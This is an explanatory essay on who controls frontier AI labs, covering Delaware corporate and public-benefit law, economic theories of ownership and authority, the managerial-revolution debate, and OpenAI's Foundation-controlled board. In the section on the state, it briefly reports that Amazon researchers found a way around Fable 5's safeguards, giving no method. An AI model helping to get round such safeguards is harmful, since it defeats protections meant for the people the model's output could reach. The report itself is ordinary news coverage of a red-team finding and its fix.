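# Who Has the Final Say over Frontier AI Researchers: Investors, Compute Suppliers and Boards

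## What it means to control an AI lab

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. Few people know how to do this work, and hardly any of them could pay for it themselves, so every frontier lab brings together people who can build a model and people who can finance one. The question of control is who decides when the two groups disagree.

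Some writers argue that AI researchers are becoming a new ruling group because their expertise is scarce. Others reply that owners still have the final say, because researchers use other people's money and computers and work under boards they do not choose. Critics of the "managerial revolution" once made a similar argument about industrial managers. Both views have some support, since researchers decide most of what happens in a lab, but owners can have them dismissed through a chain of appointments. Whether that power means owners control the lab depends on how control is defined.

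Researchers at an AI lab design and train the models. Founders and executives run the company, directors supervise the executives, and shareholders provide money in return for part ownership. Compute suppliers, mostly large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, provide the processors used to train and run the models. One person or firm can have several of these roles. For example, a founder may be a researcher with a board seat and a large block of shares, and a cloud company may also be an investor.

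### Shares, votes and boards

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It usually carries a vote and a claim on the company's profits, but a company can separate the two. Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in the US state of Delaware. Under the Delaware Code, each share carries one vote unless the company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, provides otherwise. The charter can create classes of shares with different voting and economic rights. If a founder owns a tenth of the shares with ten votes each, and all other shares carry one vote, the founder outvotes the other shareholders combined by 100 to 90.

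Shareholders elect a board of directors, which manages the business or supervises those who do. According to Open Casebook, an online law textbook, shareholders do not own and run the business, though people like to think they do. Shareholders' main power is over who sits on the board. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove a director, with or without cause. The directors usually appoint the chief executive and other officers, who hire the staff. Some large transactions, such as mergers, also need the shareholders' consent. Otherwise, each level of the company governs the one below it mainly through its power to replace the people there.

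A charter can change this chain considerably. It can let one share class elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. It can also give one director more votes than another. One can therefore learn little about who controls a lab from ownership percentages without knowing which shares elect which directors.

Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations. An ordinary board may consider other people's interests only as far as doing so serves the shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce this duty (in a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that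 is less). Members of the public and the company's researchers therefore cannot sue unless they hold enough stock.

A Delaware judge's ruling in July 2026 clarified how much room this gives a board. The law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes the case, which concerned a rescue of MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. MPower was running out of cash, and two funds that had already lent it about $109 million offered more money in return for an option to turn debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 at the last funding round. Converting the debt would raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. A separate agreement let the funds name seven directors, a majority of the board, and veto new shares, new debt, mergers and the hiring and firing of management. Other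 shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had hardly looked for a better deal. The judge dismissed the case. He held that an ordinary board that sells control must seek the best price reasonably available, but that a public benefit corporation's board has no such duty, and that the statute protects its directors if they are informed, free of conflicts and not wildly unreasonable. He left open whether a milder form of special scrutiny might apply in another case.

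The ruling weakens shareholders' control over directors but does not help employees, and MPower's public mission did not prevent its lenders from taking control of the company. The case also shows that a control right, meaning a legal power to make, block or reverse a firm's decisions, need not come from owning shares. The lenders obtained theirs by contract when the company needed money.

### What contracts leave open

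If parties can assign powers one at a time by contract, it is not obvious why ownership matters so much. *The costs and benefits of ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) gives the standard answer in economics. Contracts are incomplete because listing every right over an asset in every possible situation costs too much. The rights that the parties write down are specific rights, and all the others are residual rights. In Grossman and Hart's theory, owning an asset means having bought the residual rights over it.

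Suppose a lab and its investors have agreed on a price, a schedule of payments and a few vetoes. A year later, the lab's newest model has an ability that nobody foresaw. The researchers want to hold it back for six months, but the investors want the revenue, and no clause in the contract covers the dispute. The decision belongs to whoever has the residual control right, which is the right to decide what the contract leaves open. In a company, the board normally has that right, but whoever can replace the board has ultimate control.

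When one party gains residual rights over a business, the other loses them and has less reason to put effort into something that someone else can redirect. Grossman and Hart conclude that one firm should buy another only when gaining control raises the productivity of the buyer's management by more than losing it lowers the productivity of the seller's. On this view, a technology company that buys a lab may damage it, and the danger is greatest where the lab's value depends on its own leaders' effort.

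*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extends the idea to employees. It identifies a firm with the assets its owners control, and argues that an owner, unlike a customer, can fire people selectively. A software company that only buys a lab's services can threaten to stop buying, but if it does so it loses the leaders, the staff and the models all at once. If it owns the lab, it can dismiss the head of research and keep the models, the code and everyone else. An owner loses much less by carrying out its threat, so employees have reason to take its wishes seriously even where no contract mentions them.

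But the threat of dismissal is only as strong as what the owner would have left afterward. If the head of research was the only person who knew why the last training run worked, the owner keeps the machines but loses the use of them. *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (Rajan and Zingales, 1998) gives a better account of this situation. It argues that ownership is only one source of power inside a firm, and that access to a critical resource is another, sometimes a better one. The resource can be a machine, money, an idea or a skill.

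Their reasoning is about incentives to specialise. An engineer keeps her shares whether or not she masters the lab's systems, but access to its largest computing cluster and unpublished methods gives her power only if she learns to use them well. Once she has, the lab finds it hard to do without her. Managers who want people to develop firm-specific skills may therefore do better by rationing access than by giving away ownership.

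Capital and expertise both count as critical resources in a frontier lab. Neither can produce a model without the other, so the people who supply each can exploit the other side's dependence to get better terms, which economists call hold-up. The law protects capital more than expertise, because a court can enforce ownership of a data centre or of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but cannot make a researcher keep having good ideas. However, managers decide who can use the computing cluster, and a researcher without one can test very little at the frontier.

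### The right to decide and the power to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. This distinction resolves most of the apparent contradiction between "the experts run the place" and "the owners are in charge". Aghion and Tirole observe that shareholders have limited control over their boards, that executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. The sociologist Max Weber had made a similar point about officials, who own none of the machinery of administration but still exert a good deal of control over it. Aghion and Tirole attribute the gap between formal and real authority to information.

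An owner hires an expert to find a project. (The same model covers a board and its management, or a chief executive and a division head.) The possible projects look alike at first, and some are so bad that someone who has learned nothing about them would rather do nothing than guess. The owner's favourite project would earn her a profit of B. The expert's favourite would bring him a private benefit of b, such as new skills, a better reputation or an easier life. If his favourite is chosen, she can expect a profit of αB, where α is above 0 and at most 1 and measures how well his favourite serves her. If her favourite is chosen, he can expect a benefit of βb, where β is the corresponding measure for him.

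Both then try to find out what the projects are worth. The owner succeeds with probability E and the expert with probability e, and each can raise the odds by working harder. An owner who has found out picks her own favourite, whatever the expert recommends. If she has not found out and he has, she accepts his proposal, since αB is better than nothing and a blind guess is worse. So the expert's proposal decides with probability (1−E)e, and the owner's expected profit, before the cost of her own effort, is

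EB + (1−E)e·αB.

Suppose a board understands one technical question in five well enough to decide it (E = 0.2), while the researchers understand nine in ten (e = 0.9). The researchers' proposal then determines the outcome in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. The board decides in 20%, and in the remaining 8% neither side knows enough to act. Someone who observed a hundred of these decisions would probably conclude that the researchers ran the lab.

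The board still has all its authority, however, and can overrule the experts at any time, in the 72% as much as in the 20%. It defers to them because they know more and their aims are close enough to its own. If the directors hire their own technical adviser, or come to suspect that the experts want something quite different, the 72% can shrink quickly without any change in legal rights.

The owner limits how much she learns partly because learning takes time and effort, and partly because it weakens the expert's incentive to search. His discovery matters only when she has not made her own, so his reward for additional effort is (1−E)b, which falls as she watches more closely. Raising E from 0.2 to 0.6 halves that reward. Aghion and Tirole prove only the direction of the effect. This example assumes that the expert's chance of finding anything also halves, to 0.45.

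| | Light monitoring (E = 0.2, e = 0.9) | Close monitoring (E = 0.6, e = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner decides | 20% | 60% |
| Expert's proposal decides | 72% | 18% |
| Neither knows enough | 8% | 22% |
| Owner's expected profit if α = 0.9 | 0.85B | 0.76B |
| Owner's expected profit if α = 0.5 | 0.56B | 0.69B |

Monitoring an expert more closely triples the owner's share of the decisions, but if the expert's aims are close to hers, it leaves her worse off even before she pays for the monitoring. She gains from closer monitoring when their aims are far apart. On these numbers, she does equally well either way when α is about 0.74. An owner who leaves her researchers alone may therefore be acting out of self-interest, so her restraint is weak evidence that she has lost control.

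Experts can also protect their position by withholding information. In the model, an expert gains from making the owner better informed only if β is greater than e. The better the expert, the higher e is, and the less he gains from informing the owner. At e = 0.9, he gains only if the owner's favourite project would give him more than nine-tenths of what his own would.

Aghion and Tirole list several circumstances that move real authority downwards, including overloaded superiors, urgent decisions and a divided set of owners. A lab's board plausibly meets the first two, since its outside directors have other jobs and the company may release several models a year. The same part of the Delaware Code that puts the board in charge also makes it comfortable for directors to defer, because it fully protects them when they rely in good faith on what officers and employees report within their professional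 competence.

Reversing a decision is also harder once work is under way. Aghion and Tirole consider an owner who lets the expert start without approval and can stop him later, at some loss to herself. She steps in only when leaving him alone would hurt her more than stopping him, much as legislators impeach a president only over something serious. Years without open conflict in a lab could therefore mean that the owners were content or that they were powerless. Only cases in which owners and experts wanted different things badly enough to fight over them can show which explanation is right.

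The model favours the owner in one respect. Potential experts compete for the job, so she sets the terms and can find someone else if the first candidate declines. This is a poor description of frontier AI research, where few people have trained a leading model and rival labs want them. The basic version also doesn't need to let the expert quit, because no decision in it leaves him worse off than if he had never taken the job. A researcher who thinks a planned release is dangerous may feel worse off for having taken his. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a note that bargaining power, and an organisation's wish to keep key people, can also determine who gets his way. Formal authority over someone who can leave tomorrow for equal pay is worth less than the 20% and 72% suggest, by an amount that would have to be measured because it can't be derived from the model.

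### The state

The government ranks above all these parties and can overrule the whole company. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later it received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals from using them, including its own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Commerce Department had invoked export controls (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, while saying publicly that it disagreed with the directive. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its compute suppliers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The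 government lifted the controls on 30 June, by which time Anthropic had trained a new filter against the technique. Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed a separate executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up voluntary government access to new models for up to 30 days before their release to other partners and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, that the order and the directive together amount to a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework behind it. Conner, who works at a think tank hostile to the administration, had made the case at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. His best evidence there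 is that two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government asked it to.

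## The managerial revolution and the case that owners never lost control

Between the 1930s and the 1960s, American writers developed the claim that experts were taking power away from owners. They had railways, power companies and car makers in mind. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means thought power lay with directors and top executives, James Burnham with the people who ran production, and John Kenneth Galbraith with technical specialists. Critics replied that owners had never lost control. Both sides relied on counts of companies, which involve a good deal of guesswork.

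### How power was supposed to move down the company

Berle, a lawyer, and Means, an economist, published *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* in 1932. Bratton (2020) points out in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited* that Means produced the book's statistics. Means had published the main count a year earlier in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), where he divided ownership into two parts that usually went together: an interest in a company's profits and power over its affairs. He said that, for practical purposes, control belongs to whoever has the actual power to choose a majority of the board.

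In a company with enough small shareholders, that power falls to the management. At the end of 1929, the largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad was a provident association for the railroad's employees, which held 0.34% of the stock. The twenty largest holders together had 2.7%, and no director had as much as 0.1%. A shareholder could stay at home, cast a vote that made no difference, or sign a proxy, which transferred the vote to a committee. Since the management appointed the committee, it could more or less choose the directors who were supposed to supervise it. Means thought the closest parallel was the Catholic Church, where popes choose the cardinals who choose the next pope.

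Means classified 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside finance as ultimately controlled by their managers. These companies held 58% of the group's assets. People who owned half the stock or more controlled 11% of the companies. In nearly all the rest, control lay with a large minority shareholder or depended on a legal device such as non-voting stock. Means drew the line between minority control and management control at about 20% of the stock. He had reasonably definite information on nearly two-thirds of the companies, and he described many of his classifications as "careful guesses".

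According to Mizruchi's history of the debate, *Berle and Means revisited* (2004), Berle and Means worried about managers who answered neither to investors nor to the public. Burnham, a philosopher who had recently broken with Marxism, expected managers to become the new ruling class. In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), he argued that owning a factory means deciding who gets access to it and taking a larger share of what it makes. He thought managers already controlled access because they organised production from day to day. In a magazine summary published that year under the same title, he described capitalists as withdrawing from production into finance and then into idleness.

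Burnham thought that whoever controls access will eventually also take the larger share, since a class that no longer does anything necessary cannot keep its privileges for long. His precedent was the early capitalists, who built up their power inside feudal society and then found that they could not secure it without breaking feudalism. He expected managers to break capitalism in the same way, mainly by running a state that owned the factories.

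Burnham's managers, though, were coordinators. His definition, quoted in a hostile review in Partisan Review (1942), covers people who manage production "on the technical side", such as works superintendents and administrative engineers. By that definition, a research chemist was closer to a skilled worker than to a ruler. Applied to a frontier lab, Burnham's theory implies that the executives who organise the research would have more power than most of the people who do it.

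Galbraith (1967), an economist at Harvard, extended the argument to specialists in *The New Industrial State*. He argued that power goes to whatever is hardest to obtain or replace, which explained why it had once gone with land and later with capital. When farming dominated the economy, a landowner could easily find the little capital and labour he needed, but having capital did not guarantee anyone land. Industry reversed this, and the capitalist could then hire everybody else. By the 1960s, Galbraith thought, large companies had plenty of capital because they financed themselves out of profits. A later edition of the book reports that American businesses saved $198 billion in 1976 and individuals $78 billion. But companies could not supply themselves with specialised talent or the organisation that made it useful.

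Galbraith called everyone who brings specialised knowledge to a company's decisions the technostructure. It runs from the senior executives down to just above the clerks and manual workers. He thought power stays there because a superior can reverse one subordinate's decision by examining what the subordinate knew, but needs another group of specialists to safely review a decision that combines the knowledge of many. Power then returns to the organisation. He had learned this in the Second World War, when he ran American price control. Decisions reached his office after lawyers, accountants and industry experts had worked on them, and he could do almost nothing to change them on his own.

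Galbraith wrote that modern technology works by taking quite ordinary people, training each of them narrowly and deeply, and combining what they know, which makes genius unnecessary. Writers who see AI researchers as a new ruling group tend to take nearly the opposite view and stress how rare the researchers' talent is. If Galbraith's account is true of a frontier lab, the lab loses little when one famous researcher leaves, but it may lose almost everything when a whole team that knows how to work together leaves.

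Two passages in Galbraith's book weaken his conclusion. He concedes that leaders choose who sits in the groups that decide, and calls this perhaps their most important function. This gives leaders a lot of power, and the board has authority over them. He also admits in a footnote that when companies want to invest more than the available savings, their managers must defer to banks and sometimes give them power over decisions. A lab that has to raise outside money every year is in that position most of the time. Even for the industrial companies he had in mind, the evidence of financial independence is mixed. Mizruchi cites one study that found virtually no decline in companies' relative use of outside finance between 1925 and 1955, and another that found it was fairly low in the 1950s and rose steadily from 1966.

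### Being needed and being in charge

In "A Marx for the Managers" (1942), the sociologists Hans Gerth and C. Wright Mills attacked Burnham's central inference, that a group has a claim to rule because it is technically indispensable. Max Weber, whom Gerth and Mills later translated, had already argued that if being indispensable were enough, slaves would have ruled every economy that depended on slave labour.

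The reviewer in *Partisan Review* argued that managers had never had trouble finding competent and obedient technicians to run their plants, and that owners and dictators had no more trouble finding competent and obedient managers. Managers were weaker in Germany and Russia, which Burnham took to be closest to managerial rule, than in the United States.

This answers Burnham well but Galbraith less well. Galbraith claimed that power goes to those who are hard to replace, not to everyone whom production needs, and a slave owner could buy another slave. His example was the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The physicist Enrico Fermi and a few colleagues could have ended the work at several early stages, while General Leslie Groves, its commander, could have handed over to another general at any moment without loss.

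Even so, Galbraith's example shows Fermi with the power to stop the project. Galbraith does not say that Fermi could choose its purpose or decide what the army did with the result. An irreplaceable researcher may likewise be able to prevent a model from being built but have little influence over who uses it, at what price, or for what. Experts would rule in Burnham's sense only if their power extended to those later decisions too.

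### How small a stake is enough

Other critics disputed the claim that owners had lost control. Paul Sweezy, a Marxist economist, attacked it in "The Illusion of the 'Managerial Revolution'" (1942). In *The Theory of Capitalist Development*, published the same year, he argued that the separation of ownership and control meant that control had passed from most shareholders to a few large ones.

Means's own article contains good evidence for this reading. The Van Sweringen brothers controlled eight large railroads, with assets of over $2 billion, through an investment of less than $20 million. They used a pyramid, in which one company owns a controlling share of a second, which owns a controlling share of a third, and so on. The investment bank Dillon Read controlled the car maker Dodge, a $130 million company, with less than $2.25 million of voting stock, because four-fifths of the common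 shares and all the preferred shares carried no vote for directors. In both cases nearly all the owners had lost control to other owners.

The best evidence of what a minority shareholder can do is John D. Rockefeller Jr's open fight with Colonel Stewart, the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana. Rockefeller held 14.5% of the company, directly or through his family and charities. He asked Stewart to resign over some earlier transactions. Stewart refused, and denied Rockefeller the use of the company's proxy machinery at the next election of directors, in March 1929. The whole board backed Stewart, who also appealed to the 16,000 employees who owned shares, and the company declared a 50% stock dividend during the campaign. Rockefeller hired eminent lawyers and wrote to the shareholders at considerable expense. Four days before the election, both sides claimed a majority. Rockefeller's candidates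 won with 59% of all the votes outstanding, and Stewart left the company.

Rockefeller won with about four times the votes he owned, so he depended on other shareholders' support. Means doubted whether someone with less money and prestige could have kept control with a similar stake. The fight shows why such contests are rare, but also that management control, however secure it looks from day to day, can collapse once an owner is willing to pay for one.

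In "Corporate Ownership and Control" (1974), the sociologist Maurice Zeitlin reexamined Berle and Means's figures. According to Mizruchi, he found that they had failed to identify anyone in control of nearly half the companies they classed as management-controlled, and that managers were clearly in charge of no more than 23% of the 200. Zeitlin's objection is fair. Means wrote that the largest interest was not "known" to exceed 5% in any of the companies he assigned to the managers, so he could have missed a family that held its shares through several trusts and brokers. But 23% is a minimum for management control, and removing a company from that count does not show that it had a controlling owner.

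Robert Larner repeated the count for the 1960s with an ownership cut-off of 10%, half the nominal 20%, and declared the managerial revolution close to complete. Secondary accounts disagree about his result. According to Mizruchi, more than 80% of the 500 largest manufacturers had no shareholder above the cut-off in 1964. In a 1974 notice titled *Book Reviews*, Williamson reports that Larner put 75% of the 500 largest companies outside finance under management control in 1963. Larner also counted the 200 largest separately, and the higher figure may refer to that group. Zeitlin challenged this count too, partly with a *Fortune* article that named controlling owners in several companies that Larner had classed as management-controlled.

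| Count | Companies | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | 200 largest outside finance, 1929 | No known dominant shareholder, with a line at about 20% | Managers control 44% |
| Zeitlin, on the same companies | As above | Only clear cases of management control | Managers control at most 23% |
| Larner | 500 largest, 1963 or 1964 | No shareholder above 10% | Managers control 75%, or more than 80% |
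| Zeitlin, on Larner's companies | As above | Reanalysis, with owners named in *Fortune* | Owners control 40% or more |

Zeitlin thought owners might actually control 60% or more of companies, based on another researcher's close reading of the business press. The economist David Kotz later argued that banks controlled as many as 40% of the 200 largest companies. These figures cannot all be right, and more counting would not have reconciled them, because each researcher assumed that anyone who held more than a chosen percentage of stock was in control. Whether a 10% stake gives control depends on who holds the other 90% and what happens in a dispute.

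### Lenders, fellow directors and falling profits

A company's creditors can limit its managers without owning a share. Means had acknowledged that a bank may sometimes dictate policy to a company deeply in its debt. Zeitlin and others went further, arguing that researchers should look for control in the whole network of families, banks and boards around a company.

Much of their evidence concerned interlocking directorates, in which a director of one company also sits on the board of another. Mizruchi traced these links among large American companies at seven dates between 1904 and 1974, and found banks and insurers at the centre of the network throughout. The links probably did not give them control. In 1912, 65.2% of the links between financial and other companies were financiers sitting on the other company's board, but by 1974 that share had fallen to 46.2%. Three further studies found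 that companies replaced only a small minority of the links that ended by accident, through a director's death or retirement. A bank that controlled a company through its board seat would presumably have filled the seat again.

Dismissals are better evidence of the owners' power. David James and Michael Soref studied the chief executives whom the 500 largest American manufacturers dismissed in 1965. Mizruchi reports that the strongest predictor of dismissal was how far profits had fallen in the year before. Having a controlling owner made no significant difference. Mizruchi concludes that a board can approve everything for years and still have power, because it uses that power when results are bad. General Motors' board, for example, removed its chief executive, Robert Stempel, in 1992.

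In *Corporate Control, Corporate Power* (1981), the economist Edward Herman accepted most of these facts but still concluded that power lay with the managers. He distinguished between controlling a company, which means making its key decisions, and constraining it, which means limiting the decisions others can make. A bank that refuses to finance a new factory constrains the managers, but it does not design the factory or choose the site. Herman also concluded that managers' power had not changed what companies pursued, which was still growth and profit.

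Herman's second finding supports most of the critics' case. If managers who are free to decide for themselves do roughly what owners would have told them to do, it matters much less who formally decides. Comparisons of profits also support this view, with Larner finding owner-controlled companies only slightly more profitable than the rest. Sweezy eventually adopted it himself. In *Monopoly Capital* (1966), he and Paul Baran defended Berle and Means's figures at length but denied that the separation of ownership from control had any effect on how companies behave.

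However, similar profits can have different causes. Managers may pursue profit because they fear dismissal, because competition leaves them no choice, or because they like profit. An AI lab is a harder case than a steel company because some researchers say they want things that conflict with profit, such as a slower release or open publication. For these researchers, the difference between control and constraint matters in practice. An investor who cares only about revenue will leave safety tests to the researchers and start to care about the tests only when they delay a product.

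### Managers who become owners

Mills returned to the subject in *The Power Elite* (1956) and argued that chief executives and the very rich were no longer separate groups, because both drew their wealth and position from the same large companies. Baran and Sweezy went further and called managers the leading part of the property-owning class. If they were right, some talented people had risen through management into the class that Burnham expected managers to overthrow.

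Data on executive income offer some support. *The Ownership Income of Management*, a study of large American manufacturers, compares top executives' dividends with their salaries and bonuses. Dividends equaled 22% of salary and bonus in 1940, dropped to 11% during the war, and were still only 23% in 1960, before rising to 37% in 1963. For most of the period, the typical top executive lived mainly on pay, with stock as a useful supplement.

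A shareholding can be large for a person but tiny as a share of the company. The directors of the Pennsylvania Railroad may have held a fortune in its stock, but their shares carried almost none of the votes. In Means's terms, they had acquired an interest without acquiring power. Such holdings are enough to support the argument that managers come to want what owners want, but not the stronger claim that managers control the company as owners.

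### Three predictions for AI labs

Parts of the industrial debate do not carry over to frontier labs. Means's route to management control needs thousands of small shareholders, which a lab owned by a few large investors does not have. (Scattered ownership was unusual even then. Becht and DeLong note in *Why Has There Been So Little Block Holding in America?* that large blocks of shares are common in most other countries.) Galbraith's route needs a company that can finance itself, which a lab that depends on outside money cannot do. Both differences favour the owners. However, leading AI researchers are probably harder to replace than the managers whom the *Partisan Review* critic thought anyone could hire. The claim that owners never lost control therefore leads to predictions that could turn out to be false.

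If the critics are right, investors should win open conflicts with researchers. A fair test needs a dispute in which investors and leading researchers have committed themselves to incompatible goals. The outcome is who holds which posts, and which policy is in force, some months later. Strong evidence against the critics would be a case in which investors had the legal means to get their way but gave in because the researchers would otherwise have left. Two kinds of conflict are poor tests. When investors side with researchers against a board of mission guardians (directors whom investors do not appoint), a win for the researchers is also a win for the investors. When a founder is a researcher and also holds the votes, either role could explain the founder's win. The public record also probably makes owners look more powerful than they are, because owners who expect to lose may never start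 a fight.

Another prediction is that experts have discretion only while investors are satisfied. Researchers' freedom to choose projects, publish results and delay releases should shrink after a missed revenue target or a difficult funding round, even if nobody's legal rights change. The prediction fails if a lab disappoints its investors for years and its researchers keep their freedom, although the investors could have reduced it. Cuts in freedom alone do not prove the prediction. If labs with satisfied investors restrict their researchers just as much, the cause is more likely to be size or secrecy. Galbraith's theory predicts something slightly different, that freedom depends on how easily the lab can find money elsewhere. A lab with poor results but many willing new investors would help to distinguish the two predictions.

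The remaining prediction is that leading experts turn into owners. Means's two parts of ownership matter separately here, because stock without votes would give researchers a reason to want what investors want, while stock with votes would also give them a say. Evidence against the prediction would be leading researchers who stay on salary with small stakes, or who hold large stakes and still act to reduce their value, for instance by blocking a profitable release. But a lab may give a researcher a fortune in stock because it cannot do without her, in which case her ownership results from her power as an expert. If she could dictate her terms before she owned any stock, Galbraith better explains how she got it, even if Mills turns out to be right about what she does with it.

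## Who elects and removes the board at OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints every director of OpenAI, even though investors and current and former staff own roughly three-quarters of the company. The Foundation's own directors choose their successors, so about ten people, few of them AI researchers, ultimately control who sits on OpenAI's board.

### From charity to company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit so that they could develop AI for everyone's benefit without having to earn a return. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and at OpenAI only the directors could elect or remove a director. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), a critical study by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter, describes how the board concluded in 2019 that donations would not pay for its plans and moved the staff and the business into a for-profit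 subsidiary, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion. The subsidiary capped investors' profits at a multiple of their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors that they could lose their money and would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft came to own 49% of the subsidiary, but the nonprofit's directors gave it only a few minutes' notice before they announced Altman's dismissal in November 2023.

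In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of its subsidiary, which would become a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would run charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that this would betray OpenAI's legal purpose. That purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity, whether or not OpenAI builds it.

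Investors disliked the profit cap. Muppidi explains in *Who Will Own the New OpenAI, in One Chart* that newer investors such as SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could not make major gains unless OpenAI restructured. When SoftBank agreed in spring 2025 to lead a $40 billion funding round, it kept the right to cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

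The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged the plan in court. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control, which was the critics' main concern. OpenAI (2025) told the California office in a letter that the nonprofit would control the new corporation and become a significant shareholder in it. Not For Private Gain replied that this was not enough, because the directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to put its mission first unless its charter requires it. The two offices let the restructuring go ahead in October, after obtaining such a clause for safety and security but not for the company's other decisions. The Delaware attorney general had also pressed for fair financial terms for the nonprofit and access to OpenAI's technology, according to Delaware News (2025).

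Investors got rid of the cap on their returns and received ordinary shares. SoftBank had completed its $40 billion investment by December 2025, according to Particle News' *Leaked OpenAI Cap Table Shows Microsoft's 17x Gain*, even though the nonprofit still chose the board. SoftBank probably cared more about its returns than about who elected the directors. In Means's terms, investors gained a full interest in the company's profits and almost no power over its affairs.

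### The Foundation's powers

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N common stock. It keeps that control as long as it holds the shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI, lists the powers that come with these shares. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. OpenAI's *Our structure* says it can do so at any time. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business, issue more Class N shares or create new stock with the right to vote for directors (with an exception for one existing class, mainly for use in acquisitions). Investors who rescued OpenAI in a crisis could still ask for a majority of the board, as MPower's lenders did, but the Foundation would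 have to agree.

On most matters the company's directors balance the mission against shareholders' returns, like those of any public benefit corporation. On safety and security, the charter requires them to consider only the mission. If they think a new model needs six more months of testing, they may not count the lost revenue as a reason against the delay.

Even under this restriction, a director can argue for an early release on mission grounds, by saying that it would benefit humanity or that without the revenue OpenAI would fall behind a less careful rival. OpenAI also has not publicly explained which decisions it counts as safety and security, as Not For Private Gain (2026) complained in a September review of the company's compliance.

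A contract between the Foundation and the company lets the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for information had held up releases on other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. But he did not say how long the delays lasted or what they cost. The lack of resistance means little if they were short, because investors would be more likely to object to a delay that lost the company a year's lead over a competitor.

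### The shareholders' removal vote

Both states' texts give the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors, but they do not use that word for its power to remove them. Other shareholders can also remove directors, but doing so takes two-thirds of the votes that the Foundation does not hold, and they can remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months.

When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft owned about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees owned the remaining 47%. A removal needs two-thirds of the votes held outside the Foundation. If every share carries one vote, that is 49.3% of the company's shares. Microsoft has 36.5% of the votes that count, which is enough to block a removal. To carry one, it would need the votes of another 22.3% of the company's shares, almost half of what the other investors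 and employees own. Researchers who own shares belong to this last group, and the removal vote is the only formal say their shares give them over who sits on the board.

Even a successful vote would achieve little. The company's board has had nine members since July 2026, so shareholders could remove three in a year, and the Foundation would then name all three replacements. The Foundation would not have to choose people investors like better, though publicity from the vote might persuade it to.

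Microsoft may since have lost its power to block. By April 2026 OpenAI had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Particle News describes an unofficial spreadsheet that still lists Microsoft at 26.79% after that round, the Foundation at 25.8% and SoftBank at 11.66%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the size of the round. If the $122 billion bought new shares, those shares make up about a seventh of the company, and the stake of any shareholder who bought none should have shrunk by the same fraction.

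| | October 2025 | Unofficial spreadsheet, April 2026 | October stakes reduced by the new round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation's stake | 26% | 25.8% | 22.3% |
| Microsoft's stake | 27% | 26.8% | 23.1% |
| Microsoft's share of the removal vote | 36.5% | 36.1% | 29.8% |
| Everyone else's share of the removal vote | 63.5% | 63.9% | 70.2% |
| Can Microsoft block a removal alone? | Yes | Yes | No |

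The last column assumes that neither Microsoft nor the Foundation bought shares in the round. Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, which slightly supports this assumption. At an $852 billion valuation, a 22.3% stake is worth $190 billion and a 25.8% stake $220 billion.

A stock-market listing would spread the votes more widely. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for one in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In a September interview, Altman ruled out listing that year, partly because of the work needed on safety (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). It was also still trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation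 of $1.25 trillion, after too few investors were interested in the $30 billion it had sought in September at $1.4 trillion or more.

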